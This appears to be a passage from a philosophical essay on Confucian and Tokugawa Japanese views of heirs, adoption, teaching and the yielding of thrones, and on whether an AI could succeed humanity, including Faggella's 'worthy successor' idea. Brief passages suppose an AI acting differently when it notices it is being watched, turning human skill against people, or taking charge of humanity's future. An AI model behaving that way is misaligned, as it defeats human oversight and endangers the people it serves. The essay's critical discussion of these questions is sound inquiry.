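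The contrast depends partly on what counts as failure. An English line had failed if its last member was a daughter, while a Japanese house in the same position adopted her husband and carried on. Chen Chun would have said that both lines had ended, because he thought the dead would ignore a stranger's offerings. Kumon's numbers are good evidence that adoption kept land and names together, which is the study's subject, but they cannot show that an adopted son-in-law was a true heir, a question on which the Japanese themselves disagreed.

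### The dispute in Ansai's school

In 1663 the shogunate told its retainers to prefer heirs of their own surname but allowed outsiders when there was no suitable relative. The domains mostly followed the same policy. Japanese Confucians could therefore argue about outside heirs with little danger that anyone would enforce their conclusions. According to *Tokugawa-relationship-degrees*, a web page on Confucian ritual in Japan, the historian James McMullen found that most of them sided with principle.

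The school of Yamazaki Ansai (1619–1682), a devoted follower of Zhu Xi, argued most about outside heirs. Tsunakawa 綱川 (2025) shows in *近世前期武家社会における儒学受容の一齣* that the school's professional scholars mostly opposed the practice, while two samurai who had studied its teachings defended it. Ansai wrote no treatise on the subject, but he regarded adopting outside heirs as a warrior custom and would not accept it.

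His pupil Asami Keisai published the main attack in 1692. He collected precedents from Chinese histories and from Zhu Xi's sayings, including criticism of the state of Zeng for its outside heir. He praised men adopted as children who went back to their original surname when they learned of their birth. His opponents argued that everything in heaven and earth shares a single *qi*, so a stranger's son is not really a stranger. Keisai replied that fathers and sons have their own places within that single *qi*, and that a man can no more turn another family's child into his son than a son can change places with his father. He added that someone who can make a stranger his son by argument could disown his real son in the same way.

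Inaba Usai, a generation younger, called adoption something people had invented for their own advantage. He thought a house whose *qi* had run out should be allowed to end. Mencius had called having no heir the great failing, and Usai thought adopting an outsider only hid it. He believed that contact with the ancestors required a blood tie, so in his view a family that adopted an outsider still had no heir.

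Some members of the school were suspicious even of heirs with the right surname. Satō Naokata allowed a younger son to become such an heir, but laughed at people who were complacent about it, because the arrangement still made two roots out of what should be one. Miyake Shōsai wrote that a hand cannot serve as a foot, and that an uncle cannot become a father or a nephew a son. This view was stricter than Chinese law and contradicted the *Gongyang*'s rule that whoever becomes a man's heir is his son.

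These principles could be hard on the people involved. Shōsai had gone back to his own original surname, and he made his students do the same. One of them, Rusu Kisai, had entered another family because his father begged him to, and regretted it so much that he thought of suicide. He went to Kyoto to ask Shōsai what to do. Shōsai reportedly told him that he could not satisfy both heavenly principle and human feeling, and that it was better to injure feeling. Kisai left a letter for his adoptive father and went away. (Tsunakawa could not trace the original source of Shōsai's reply.)

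In 1722, the samurai Atobe Yoshiaki defended outside heirs by comparing adoption to grafting. He wrote that a family should first look for someone of its own line, but if there is nobody, it can adopt an outsider, as a gardener grafts a large Bungo plum onto the stock of a small plum. The branch grows by taking in the stock's *qi*, so the *qi* continues, although the tree will never again bear the small plum's flowers or fruit. Atobe thought this worked because both were plums. He believed that people born in Japan shared one *qi*, but that adopting a foreigner would be like grafting a persimmon onto a peach, and the graft would not take.

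Atobe's pupil Mita Yoshikatsu, a samurai of the Marugame domain, published a book of advice on adoption in 1732. He argued that all Japanese, apart from immigrants, were descended from the gods, so no Japanese was a complete outsider. Japan had also had reigning empresses, so he saw no harm in a family adopting its daughter's husband, which he considered a way of letting the daughter inherit.

The appeal to divine ancestry is weak. The ancestry is mythical, and if it makes every Japanese man eligible to be any family's heir, it cannot explain why families should look among their relatives first. It also failed to persuade Tani Jinzan, another Confucian who accepted the myth. He thought that different surnames came from different gods, and opposed outside heirs to keep those lines pure.

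Yoshikatsu's case is stronger on what an heir does. He had been adopted as a child himself, and regretted his mistakes towards his adoptive father, who had since died. A samurai's heir received a stipend and owed service for it, so keeping the house going was a duty to his lord as well as to his parents. Yoshikatsu thought an adopted heir should take both the surname and the family name of the house, because a man who took its stipend and kept his old surname was close to a fraud. If the heir had no children, he must adopt in turn.

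Miwa Shissai went further in defending the house. He argued that a lord's house included his vassals, whose families might have served it for generations. If the house ended because no relative could inherit, they would be turned out through no fault of their own. He answered the objection about blood by saying that blood ties run out after five generations anyway, adapting the Chinese rule that limited how far mourning duties extend. He even thought a lord could pass over an unfit child for a worthy outsider. *Tokugawa-relationship-degrees* suggests that this may have been an extreme view among Confucians. Kumazawa Banzan, a more cautious scholar, had doubts about strict enforcement but preferred gradual change.

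If an heir's purpose is to reach the dead through shared *qi*, Keisai and Usai were right, and Atobe's plum tree is an ingenious evasion. If it is to look after a house on which living people depend, Shissai was right. Families could see that their vassals still had an income and that somebody had tended the graves. They could not check whether their ancestors had accepted the offerings, so it is not surprising that Shissai's concern prevailed in practice.

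### Could an AI hold the office?

No Tokugawa writer considered a machine heir, so applying these arguments to AI is an inference. If headship is an office, an AI's lack of human blood would not in itself disqualify it, but it would have to be able to do the work. An AI might well protect property and run a business. It could also choose a successor, though it would have less reason to hand over the headship. Human heads grew old and often retired, but an AI that did not age might stay in charge indefinitely, which would end the succession.

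Honouring the dead is harder, because Confucius expected reverence as well as service. An AI that feels nothing might say every prayer on the right day and still fall short.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) give some support to this objection in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, which examines how people's expectations of one another depend on their relationship. People would usually condemn a parent who refused to feed a hungry child, but might excuse a restaurant owner who refused to feed someone who could not pay. AI systems can now play many such roles convincingly, but Earp and colleagues say that present systems can only simulate recognising the duties of a relationship and cannot act because they recognise them. If so, a present AI could imitate an heir at the altar but could not honour anyone there. They also point out that a company usually shapes what an AI does,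 so the AI's devotion to the dead could partly be the result of that company's business decisions.

Future systems might be different. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could in principle be a person without sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted someone as a full member of society if they had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, an idea of what is worth pursuing. They argue that neither capacity requires feelings. They do not think current AI systems have these capacities, or that future ones will develop them by accident. Designers would have to build them in, and the system would have to keep exercising them over time, so a copy that existed for a few minutes would probably not be a person.

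Being a person is not enough to make someone an heir, since Chen Chun turned away the butcher's son, who was a person. But an artificial person of this kind, unlike a mere imitation, could accept that it owes humans a debt and act for that reason. It is less clear whether this would amount to reverence. Reverence is partly a matter of taking someone seriously and putting their claims before one's own convenience, and a being without feelings might manage that. But the mourning rules gave outward form to a loss the son was supposed to feel, and it is hard to see what an heir who felt no loss would be expressing. An AI without feelings could at best be a conscientious heir that did not grieve.

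This is less damaging than it sounds, because Yoshikatsu did not expect an adopted son to feel what a natural son feels. He wrote that birth parents love their child spontaneously, while adoptive parents and their son have to establish the love between them. He based their relationship on *gi*, or righteousness, and expected it to take effort and much patience. But he also warned both sides against wondering what the other really felt, because suspicion over small things could grow into a serious quarrel. Two people who live together for years can learn to trust each other in this way. People who appointed an AI as heir would have good reason to wonder what lay behind its behavior, and if it acted as heir only after they died, they could not watch how it behaved in that role.

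All these adopted heirs were human, even the complete strangers. A son-in-law's children had the blood of the house through their mother, and any adopted man could marry, grow old and join the family's dead. Even Atobe and Yoshikatsu, who defended outside heirs, excluded foreigners. A modern reader can reject that prejudice by widening Atobe's "plum" from Japanese people to all people, but an AI would still be a persimmon. Someone could widen it again to include anything formed by human language. Keisai's warning would then apply, because a definition of the family loose enough to let in a machine might also be loose enough to leave out some people.

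Shissai's argument does not support an AI inheriting after human extinction, since he wanted to save the house for the sake of its vassals, and nobody would be left to depend on it. It might support an AI taking charge while people were still alive, particularly if they had governed themselves badly. On his view a lord could pass over an unfit child for an abler stranger, and an AI might be that stranger. But the only sons of Hagi who lost their place at home went to other houses as heirs, and humanity's children would have no other house to go to if they were passed over for an AI.

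## Students, works and likeness

The outsiders whom Japanese families adopted joined a house and took its name. But early Chinese writers also knew of people who lived on without a family's help, because later generations remembered their words or students carried on their work. This looks like the most promising way for an AI to continue humanity's line, since it requires neither a human body nor a surname.

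### What does not perish

5000yan's *死而不朽 (Deathless Legacy)* retells a story from the *Zuo Tradition* about Mu Shu, a minister of Lu who visited Jin in 549 BCE. The powerful Fan Xuanzi asked him what "dying without perishing" meant, and wondered if it described a family like his own, which he traced back to before the reign of Shun. Mu Shu thought it did not, because keeping up a family's name, temple and sacrifices was ordinary. He named three things that do not perish: first the virtue a person establishes, then their achievements, and lastly their words. His example was a dead minister of Lu whose sayings people still repeated.

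Mu Shu was himself head of the Shusun, the lineage for whose sake Shuya had drunk poison a century earlier, so he knew what a secure family was worth. (Having sons did not keep him fed, either. Eleven years later an illegitimate son withheld his meals until he starved.)

Mu Shu does not contradict Mencius, though. He can consider an unbroken family line nothing special without saying that one may let it end. He ranks achievements while Mencius ranks failings, so a great minister who refused to marry could be both imperishable and unfilial. Any farmer with a son could expect offerings after his death, but few farmers left words that outlasted them. A successor that preserved only humanity's virtue, deeds and words would therefore keep a good record of only a few thousand people and very little of everyone else.

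Being remembered also requires someone who remembers. Davies (2019), in *On Immortality*, quotes the sinologist Simon Leys, who took the old Chinese view to be that "man only survives in man", through the memory of posterity and the written word. If he is right, human writings stored in a machine after human extinction would no more help people survive than a scroll in a sealed tomb. Leys was contrasting human memory with heaven and monuments, not with AI, and an AI that read the writings and acted on them would arguably be doing more than storing them. It would then be an admirer of the dead, as Mu Shu was of the minister he quoted, but Mu Shu was not the minister's heir and nobody expected him to make offerings at the minister's altar.

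### Hu Shi's ancestral hall

Hu Shi, a leading Chinese liberal of the early twentieth century, extended immortality to everyone. Davies translates long passages of his 1919 essay *Immortality: My Religion*, in which Hu Shi calls each person a "lesser self", shaped by countless other people and past events and shaping countless others in turn. Society as a whole is the "greater self". The lesser self dies, but the greater self preserves its every word and deed, good or bad. Hu Shi compares the greater self to an ancestral hall that commemorates virtues, and to a book of posthumous judgements that generations of filial sons cannot alter. The second comparison is close to Mencius's remark about the shameful names of tyrants.

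It follows that nobody needs children to be immortal. Hu Shi had preached "no-heirism", using the two characters, *wu hou*, that Mencius uses for the worst unfilial failing. In a poem of the same year he admitted that he could no longer advertise the doctrine, because a son had arrived though he hadn't wanted one. He told the boy to grow up to be an upright man, and not to be his filial son.

Hu Shi's theory is hard to fault as an account of influence, and it is much fairer to farmers than Mu Shu's. But it makes immortality so easy to get that it provides no way to distinguish a good successor from a bad one. Any AI that people had shaped would preserve their deeds in this sense, but so would a river they had poisoned. Hanson's wide definition of "descendant" has much the same weakness.

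Hu Shi's essay is more useful on duty. He says that each lesser self has a responsibility to the greater self's whole past and future, and must ask how to be worthy of that past without bringing calamity on the future. He assumes that society will continue and be made up of people. An AI could be a link in his chain of causes, but someone who ended human society to make it one would struggle to show that this was not a calamity.

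Davies also describes how the greater self became too narrowly defined during the Cultural Revolution, when it came to mean only Mao and his cause. A popular slogan urged people to be never-rusting screws in the revolutionary machine. Hu Shi's greater self had included the flaws of innumerable people as well as their merits. A company that built a successor to embody its own idea of the best in humanity would make a similar reduction, however attractive the idea.

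### Mourning a teacher

A student accepts a debt to a particular person, whereas works can survive without anyone taking responsibility for them. Mencius describes such students in 3A4. When Confucius died, his disciples mourned for three years, as a son owed his father. Then they packed, took leave of their fellow disciple Zigong, wept together until they lost their voices, and went home. Zigong returned to the grave, built a hut beside it, and lived there alone for another three years.

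In a story in the *Record of Rites*, Confucius's disciples were unsure what mourning they owed him. Zigong recalled that Confucius had mourned his student Yan Yuan as he would a son, but without the mourning dress, and proposed that they mourn Confucius as a father in the same way. So they grieved like sons for as long as sons did, but did not wear a son's hemp. An adopted heir wore the hemp whatever he felt, because he had taken a son's place, which the disciples had not done. Confucius's son had died before him, but a grandson survived to continue the family.

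Confucius himself noticed the difference between a student and a son. In the *Analects*, the other disciples give Yan Yuan a grand funeral against Confucius's wishes. Yan Yuan's father was still alive and had his own views about the coffin. Confucius laments that Yan Yuan looked on him as a father, but that he could not treat Yan Yuan as a son.

Mencius tells the story of the mourners to shame Chen Xiang, who had studied under Chen Liang for decades but took up a rival's teaching soon after Chen Liang died. Chen Liang came from Chu, a southern state that Mencius regarded as half barbarian. He had gone north to study the Way of Confucius, and Mencius says hardly any northern scholar surpassed him. So a man could belong fully to the tradition without coming from the people who began it.

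The last passage of the *Mencius*, 7B38, describes a succession of this kind. Some five hundred years separated the sage kings Yao and Shun from King Tang, Tang from King Wen, and King Wen from Confucius. At each stage a few people knew the sage's Way because they had seen him, and centuries later another sage knew it because he had heard of it. Mencius adds that he is living only a century after Confucius and close to his home, yet there seems to be nobody, so perhaps there will be nobody. The book ends with this worry that the line may have no heir. The succession does not depend on blood. In 4B1 Mencius says that Shun and King Wen came from opposite edges of the known world and lived a thousand years apart, but that their conduct matched "like uniting the two halves of a seal" (Chinese Notes translation).

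Later Confucians called this succession the transmission of the Way. It could survive an interruption that would end a family line. Zhu Xi closed his commentary on the *Mencius* with an epitaph for the philosopher Cheng Hao (1032–1085). According to the epitaph, nobody transmitted the sages' learning after Mencius died, until Cheng recovered it from surviving books fourteen centuries later.

Zhu Xi also supplied the strongest classical argument that a student can be an heir. In his theory of sacrifice, an ancestor's response depended on the *qi* he shared with his descendants, which left it unclear why anyone should make offerings to Confucius in a school. He answers this in the third chapter of the *Classified Conversations*, a collection of his students' notes. He says that the sages' Way and achievements last for all generations, and that a person who practises that Way and passes on their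 mind has taken up their burden, so his *qi* connects with theirs. He compares this to descendants who shoulder what their ancestors built.

So, at least for sages, practising their Way can take the place of blood descent. This text strongly supports the case for AI heirs, but it covers less than it seems to. Zhu Xi does not say that a student can make offerings to his teacher's parents, or to anyone else who left no Way to practise. He still wanted the Kong family to look after the Kong dead. At best, the offerings of an AI that met his condition could reach Confucius and Mencius, but not a weaver who had died without a son.

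Zhu Xi's condition is also demanding, because it requires someone who practises the Way, and a person can fail to do that even after years of study. Chen Xiang presumably remembered everything his old teacher had told him when he abandoned those teachings.

### The wasp and the unlike son

Yang Xiong (53 BCE–18 CE), a Confucian of the Han dynasty, based his best-known image of teaching on an old belief about wasps. People had seen a kind of wasp carry caterpillars to its nest, and young wasps later emerge, and supposed that the wasp had adopted the caterpillars. In *Learning and Practice* (Chinese Text Project), the opening chapter of Yang's *Model Sayings*, the wasp tells the caterpillar "Be like me, be like me" until, after a while, it becomes like the wasp. Yang exclaims at how quickly the seventy disciples became like Confucius. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says that a teacher is a mould,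 though many moulds fail to shape anything, and that Confucius "forged" Yan Yuan as a smith forges metal.

The caterpillar in the story, the *mingling*, gave Chinese a common word for an adopted child. The physician Tao Hongjing pointed out around 500 CE that the story's natural history is wrong. The wasp lays its own eggs and stocks the nest with captured creatures for its young to eat. The young resemble the wasp because they are its offspring, and they eat the caterpillar it supposedly adopted. A pessimist about AI might prefer this version, with human writing as the caterpillar and the company that trains on it as the wasp.

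Yang's word for "like" is *xiao* 肖 (a different character from the *xiao* of filial piety). A good son was supposed to take after his father, so the negative *buxiao* ("unlike") was the ordinary term for an unworthy son. Mencius applies it in 5A6 to the sons of both Yao and Shun.

The word *buxiao*, "unlike" one's father, implies that likeness does not make someone an heir. Only somebody's son can be *buxiao*, because a stranger who is unlike your father has not let anyone down. The unlike son is a disappointing heir, but he is still the heir. Likeness was a standard for judging heirs whose position rested on something else, much as grades are a standard for judging pupils who are already enrolled at a school. By this reasoning, a student who resembles his teacher is not more truly his son than a wastrel of the teacher's own blood.

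According to Mencius 3A4, after Confucius died, three of his disciples thought that another disciple, You Ruo, resembled him, and they wanted to serve You Ruo as they had served Confucius. They pressed Zengzi to join them, but he refused, saying that Confucius had been like cloth washed in the great rivers and bleached in the autumn sun, so white that nothing could surpass it. In the Han historian Sima Qian's version, the disciples did make You Ruo their teacher. They then asked him how Confucius had known that it would rain on a certain day and that a childless man would have five sons after turning forty. You Ruo could not answer, and they told him to leave the teacher's seat.

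### The figures in the tomb

Another passage on human likenesses, in Mencius 1A4, also mentions heirs and so could be brought into an argument about AI. In James Legge's translation, printed in Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang I*, Mencius first gets King Hui of Liang to agree that there is no difference between killing a man with a stick, with a sword, or by misrule. He then points out that the king has fat meat in his kitchen and fat horses in his stables while people lie dead of hunger in the countryside. Next he quotes Confucius's wish that whoever first made human figures to bury with the dead should have no heir, and explains that Confucius said this because the man made semblances of people and put them to that use. Mencius then asks what one should think of a ruler who lets real people starve.

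The passage offers almost no support for a critic of AI who quotes the curse as a prophecy that we will end without posterity because we have made semblances of human beings. Mencius is attacking a king for letting his subjects die, and he mentions the figures as a lesser wrong that the king would already condemn. The figures were servants for a dead master, and no one suggested they should inherit from him. In the *Record of Rites*, Confucius accepts some substitutes for people in tombs, such as bundles of straw, but condemns lifelike figures because using them comes close to using living people. He evidently worried that those who get used to disposing of human likenesses will treat human beings the same way.

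If that worry applies to AI at all, it applies to people who make humanlike systems in order to use them up, and it concerns what this does to the users, not whether such a system could carry on a line. Mencius's argument from the lesser wrong to the greater does apply to anyone planning a handover. Whatever they think about the semblances, they should be more concerned about what happens to the living.

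### An AI as a student

Teaching is the means of continuation that fits AI best, though this is an inference, since the classical writers did not consider machines. Much of a language model's training amounts to repeating the wasp's "be like me" billions of times. Developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, adjusting it each time it is wrong, and then train it further towards the answers they prefer.

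Two obvious objections to an AI carrying on the Way, that it does not come from the people whose Way it is and that it has never met its teachers, have little force in this tradition. Chen Liang was also an outsider, since he did not come from the north. Mencius says in 4B22 that he was born too late to be a disciple of Confucius and learned from him through others, and Cheng Hao had only books. In Chinese Text Project's *Yuan and Qian*, a later chapter of the *Model Sayings*, Yang Xiong says the seventy disciples heard and saw new things every day in Confucius's company, and that literary composition was not worth the trouble by comparison. An AI that has only the writing has missed a good deal, but no more than every Confucian since the fifth century BCE.

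It is harder to say who the model's teacher is. Yang observed that even a one-scroll book supports endless interpretations and needs a teacher to settle them, just as even a one-lane market needs someone to fix prices. A model learns from Confucius and Mozi, and from people who mourned for three years as well as people who thought this a waste of time. Mencius spent much of his career trying to stop people from learning from both sides. The company that decides which answers to reward is in effect the teacher who settles the interpretation, so the model may be the company's student more than humanity's.

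You Ruo's case suggests that even if the company chose well and the model sounded like a sage, that would not be enough. Modern China offers a better example. Davies describes the novelist Wang Shuo, whose characters in the 1980s spoke the Party's Maoist language fluently as a joke, and compares them with Soviet parodists who imitated official speech so closely that people often could not tell support from ridicule. The language survived after the belief had gone, so someone who judged the transmission of Maoism by the quality of the prose would have wrongly concluded that it was succeeding.

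Confucius distinguished students who could use what he taught from those who only repeated it. In the *Analects*, he says he could talk to Yan Yuan all day without hearing any disagreement, as if Yan Yuan were stupid. But when he looked into what Yan Yuan did on his own, he found him putting the lessons into practice and concluded that he was not stupid. He also refused to go on teaching anyone who could not come back with the other three corners of a thing after being shown one. Yang Xiong ranked practising what one has learned first, putting it into words second, and teaching others third.

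Language models do tolerably well with the three corners, since they apply what they have learned to cases that are not in their training text. They are also good at Yang's second and third activities. How they behave on their own is what matters for an heir, and it is the hardest to examine, because a system clever enough to be an heir might well notice when it was being watched.

A student also goes beyond what he received, which a copy cannot do. Chinese Notes' *Glossary and Vocabulary for Xunzi 荀子, 勸學篇第一 Chapter 1* lists a phrase by the Confucian Xunzi about dye that comes from the indigo plant and is bluer than it. Confucius complained that Yan Yuan was no help to him because Yan Yuan liked everything he said. He also said that one should not give way even to one's teacher where goodness is at stake. Moravec and Sutton want successors who improve on us, and that wish would not have shocked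 Confucians in a teacher. But the improvement has to be in the thing taught, and Mencius would not have been pleased by an archer who became a better shot than his master but a worse man.

He tells this story in 4B24. Pang Meng learned everything the great archer Yi could teach him, decided that only Yi was still better than he was, and killed him. Mencius says Yi was partly to blame, and explains why with the story of another archer, Zizhuo Ruzi, who was fleeing an enemy force and was too ill that day to hold his bow. When Zizhuo heard who was chasing him, he said he would live, because the pursuer had been taught by one of his own pupils, an upright man who would have chosen upright pupils. The pursuer did spare him. He said he could not bear to use Zizhuo's own art to harm him, but could not neglect his lord's orders either, so he knocked the heads off his arrows against a wheel, shot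 four of them, and went home.

Mencius thus held a teacher responsible for the character of those he made powerful, even if he had taught them only archery. The story also sets a minimum for any AI that claims to be our student. It need not grieve for us or wear mourning hemp, but if it would turn human skill against people because they were in its way, it would fail as a student just as Pang Meng did, however much it had learned.

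### Why Mencius still wanted heirs

Mencius's students did far more for his name than any sons he had. According to Eno, they compiled his book and probably embellished and censored it, but their portrait of a brilliant and irritating man is too uneven to be an invention. In 7A20, Mencius lists a gentleman's three joys as having his parents alive and his brothers well, having nothing to be ashamed of, and finding the most talented people in the world to teach. He does not mention having children. He still said that having no heir was the worst unfilial failing, though a man with these tastes might have said that good students make heirs unnecessary.

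One reason is that Mencius thought fathers and teachers have different roles. In 4A18 he explains why a gentleman does not teach his own son. A teacher has to insist on what is correct and gets angry when the pupil falls short, and the son can then retort that his father doesn't live up to it either. The ancients therefore taught each other's sons. Reproaches of this sort had ruined Kuang Zhang's relations with his father. A family tie has to survive failure. The dead could therefore rely more on a son, who remained a son even if he was *buxiao*, than on a student, who stopped being one if he abandoned the teaching.

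Another reason is that the disciples went home. They had parents and ancestors of their own, and three years was as long as they could mourn someone outside the family. Teaching also depended on families to produce students. AI weakens this argument, since an AI has no family waiting for it and could train its own successors. A Confucian who relied only on these practical reasons would have to admit that a machine student might do better than the human ones.

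Passing on the Way cannot release anyone from the duty to have heirs, because that duty is part of the Way. In 4A27, immediately after the saying about heirs, Mencius says that the substance of benevolence is serving one's parents. Someone who learned the Way from him and then let his family line die out would have failed to learn it.

This implies fairly directly that an AI that had truly learned from Mencius would not offer itself as a replacement for human heirs. It would want people to have their own heirs and would help them do so. If humanity still died out, the AI could do as Zigong did for Confucius and stay by the grave after everyone else had gone. But Confucius had a grandson, so Zigong was not making up for the lack of an heir.

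## Taking over rule without continuing the line

The transmission of the Way begins with Yao and Shun, followed by Yu. In legend the three also ruled one after another, although none was his predecessor's son. In English, "succession" covers both this and a son inheriting from his father, but Mencius had a word for each. In 5A6 he quotes Confucius as saying that Yao and Shun yielded the throne (*shan*), while the Xia, Shang and Zhou dynasties continued it from father to son (*ji*), and that the principle was the same. An argument that machines would be fitter than people to take charge of the future supports yielding to them, but does not show that they would continue anyone's line.

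### Who gave Shun the throne?

In 5A5, included in *Wan Zhang I* with James Legge's translation, a disciple asks whether Yao gave the kingdom to Shun. Mencius says no, because the Son of Heaven cannot give the kingdom to anyone, and says that Heaven gave it to Shun. The disciple then asks whether Heaven issued instructions. Mencius replies that Heaven does not speak, but shows its will through a man's conduct and the way his affairs turn out. A ruler can recommend a successor to Heaven, as a lord can recommend a man to the king, but he cannot make Heaven accept him.

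Yao tested Shun in two ways. He had Shun preside over the sacrifices, and the spirits enjoyed them, which Mencius takes as Heaven's acceptance. He also had Shun manage the government, and the people were content, which showed that they accepted him too. Shun assisted Yao for twenty-eight years, and Yao remained king throughout. In 5A4 Mencius dismisses the story that Yao had stood before Shun as a subject, calling it a yokel's tale.

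When Yao died, Shun completed the three years of mourning and then went south of the South River to leave the way clear for Yao's son. But the lords who came to court and people with lawsuits went to Shun instead of the son, and singers sang about Shun instead. He returned and took the throne only after this. Mencius says that if Shun had moved into Yao's palace and put pressure on the son, it would have been usurpation. He ends with an old saying that Heaven sees as the people see and hears as the people hear.

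A candidate could also fail the test. Shun recommended Yu, who served for seventeen years. When Shun died, Yu withdrew, and the people followed him. Yu then recommended his minister Yi, but when Yi withdrew, everyone went to Yu's son, saying that he was the son of their ruler. Yi had served only seven years, and Yu's son was able, whereas Mencius calls the sons of Yao and Shun *buxiao*, unlike their fathers. Mencius rejects the view, held by some in his time, that virtue had declined when Yu's throne went to his son, since Yu had put forward his minister and the people preferred the son.

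Mencius makes it hard for an outsider to qualify to rule. A commoner needs virtue equal to Shun's or Yu's and a recommendation from the reigning king. Confucius never ruled because no king recommended him. Once a throne passes from father to son, Heaven removes only rulers as tyrannical as the last kings of the Xia and the Shang. A good minister may be able to correct a lesser offender. When the young Shang king Tai Jia overturned the laws of the dynasty's founder, his minister Yi Yin confined him at Tong for three years and brought him back to the capital once he had reformed.

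All this is doubtful as history. Han Fei, a philosopher born not long after Mencius died, wrote that Shun forced Yao out and that Yu did the same to Shun. But Mencius's claim that a king cannot give his kingdom away also applied to an event of his own time. In about 316 BCE, King Kuai of Yan handed his state to his chief minister, reportedly after advisers told him it would earn him Yao's reputation. Civil war followed, and then the invasion by Qi that led Mencius to resign. In 2B8, Mencius says that the king had no right to give Yan to another man and that the minister had no right to receive it.

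### What happened to the old families

Yao had nine sons, according to 5A1, and taking the throne did not make Shun his son too. Shun had also married Yao's two daughters, and a Japanese house might have adopted such a son-in-law, but he remained the son of the father who had tried to kill him. Mencius says in 5A4 that the greatest way to honour a parent is to support him with the whole kingdom, and that Shun did this for his own father.

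Yao's own family continued his line. Sima Qian writes in the *Records of the Historian* that the sons of Yao and Shun both held territory so that they could sacrifice to their ancestors. They kept their own dress, rites and music. When they came to court, the new ruler received them as guests, not subjects, to show that he did not presume to keep everything for himself. The *Record of Rites* lists Yao among those whom Shun's house honoured in its own sacrifices, so a successor could also pay his predecessor this respect, but this did not relieve Yao's son of his duty to sacrifice.

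The founders of the Zhou dynasty treated older royal families in the same way. According to the *Record of Rites*, after King Wu defeated the Shang, he granted land to the descendants of Yao and Shun before he had even stepped down from his chariot. He then settled the descendants of the Xia in Qi (a small state, not the powerful Qi that Mencius served) and those of the Shang in Song. Legge, in a note to *The Li Yun*, a chapter of the same collection, explains that the lords of these two states received their land so that they could continue their royal ancestors' sacrifices, which they performed as representatives of the Xia and Shang lines, not as lords of minor states. The lords of Lu had no such justification for using royal rites, because the Zhou kings were still reigning and could perform their own.

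This generosity was risky. The Zhou first entrusted the Shang sacrifices to the last king's son, Wu Geng, who rebelled within a few years. The Zhou killed him, then gave the state of Song to another member of his family instead of letting the line end. The house of Song lasted some seven and a half centuries, until 286 BCE.

*Analects* 20.1 praises the practice. It opens with Yao's words to Shun on handing over the throne, including a warning that Heaven's favour will end for good if the people fall into want. It then describes a ruler, whom commentators usually identify as King Wu, who revived extinguished states, continued (*ji*) broken lines and brought back good men who had gone into hiding. These acts won the hearts of all the people, so they were politically useful as well as pious.

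Mencius applied a similar standard to a conquest of his own day. In 1B11, after Qi has occupied Yan, he asks the king of Qi how it can be right to kill people's fathers and brothers, pull down their ancestral temples and carry off their precious vessels. He advises the king to send back the captives, leave the vessels where they are, consult the people of Yan about a new ruler, and withdraw.

Together these texts suggest a general rule, though none of them states it. A worthier man may take over from a family unfit to rule, but this does not make him the family's heir, and he must leave it able to continue its own line.

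How much he must leave is harder to say. The kings whom Mencius served in Qi belonged to the Tian family, which had taken the state from its old ruling house. Sima Qian says that the Tian moved the last duke of that house to the coast and left him the income of one town for his ancestors' sacrifices. The duke died there without an heir in about 379 BCE, around the time Mencius was born, and the town went to the Tian. The old line had ended almost at once, even though the Tian had observed the custom.

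Song and the smaller Qi did far better, but even they lost much of what they were supposed to preserve. In *Analects* 3.9 Confucius says that he can describe the rites of the Xia and the Shang, but that Qi and Song have too few records and learned men to confirm his account. An archive carefully kept by an AI could have helped them preserve more.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm called Emerj, has done the most to promote the idea of a successor that earns its place by merit. He calls it a "worthy successor", meaning an AI so good that one would prefer it to humanity to decide the future of life. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, reports that Faggella's written definition describes a successor more capable and intelligent than the whole of humanity, better able to survive, and "(subsequently)"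 of greater moral value. The word "subsequently" suggests that he expects the moral value to come from the other qualities. Elsewhere he has specifically asked that the successor be conscious and that it keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, which he calls autopoiesis.

Faggella thinks humanity will probably "fade out" soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He said on Sutner's podcast that he doubted we would have much control over this, but that we might at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out". He does not welcome every AI that might displace us, and in Wright's interview with him, *AI After Us* (2026), the two discuss succession scenarios to avoid.

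Faggella held symposia on the worthy successor in San Francisco and New York in 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the second, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did members of think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He thought we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine. Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

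Over drinks afterwards, one guest, a biologist, hoped that AI would work out how to merge with human beings, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. Another, a researcher from a large AI company, did not mind if nobody survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The researcher took comfort in the idea that humanity's line would continue, but Faggella's argument does not depend on this. If what matters is how far the flame spreads, the argument is just as strong for an AI that had learned nothing from us.

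Vox objects that value is always value to someone, and that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point. Humans are valuable to humans, so we need not accept our own destruction for the sake of a more valuable species. This gives us a reason to refuse, but it is a weaker answer to Faggella than it looks, because if his successor is conscious, its life has value to it too. The article's political objection is harder to dismiss. Several rich supporters of successionism also want to escape the control of democratic governments, and some have become close to the Trump administration. Letting them choose a ruler for everybody would be a bad way to decide, whatever one thinks of cosmic value.

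The article concedes that the human species has always changed, and calls for a new humanism to help judge which changes to embrace. The example of Yao and Shun shows that deciding who should rule need not settle who should exist, but it does not provide such a humanism.

### Shun's terms

No Confucian source applies 5A5 to AI, and Mencius had only human rulers in mind. Extended to AI, his reasoning would support a good deal of Faggella's position. Mencius shows no regret that Yao's own son did not rule. He thought a kingdom should have a good king, and Shun, who succeeded Yao, had been working in the fields. It would be odd to accept this about families and still insist that humans must hold the highest office forever, however badly they do it, because they always have.

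*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts Faggella's view with one it calls "humanity forever", on which a future where AI successors are in charge might seem empty even if nothing in it offended us morally. On the Mencian view, AI could in principle be in charge, as long as people still existed and had children. At the symposium, Faggella offered his audience a choice between tying all their moral hopes to human chromosomes and asking "cosmic questions", but someone can want the human line to continue without tying every hope to it.

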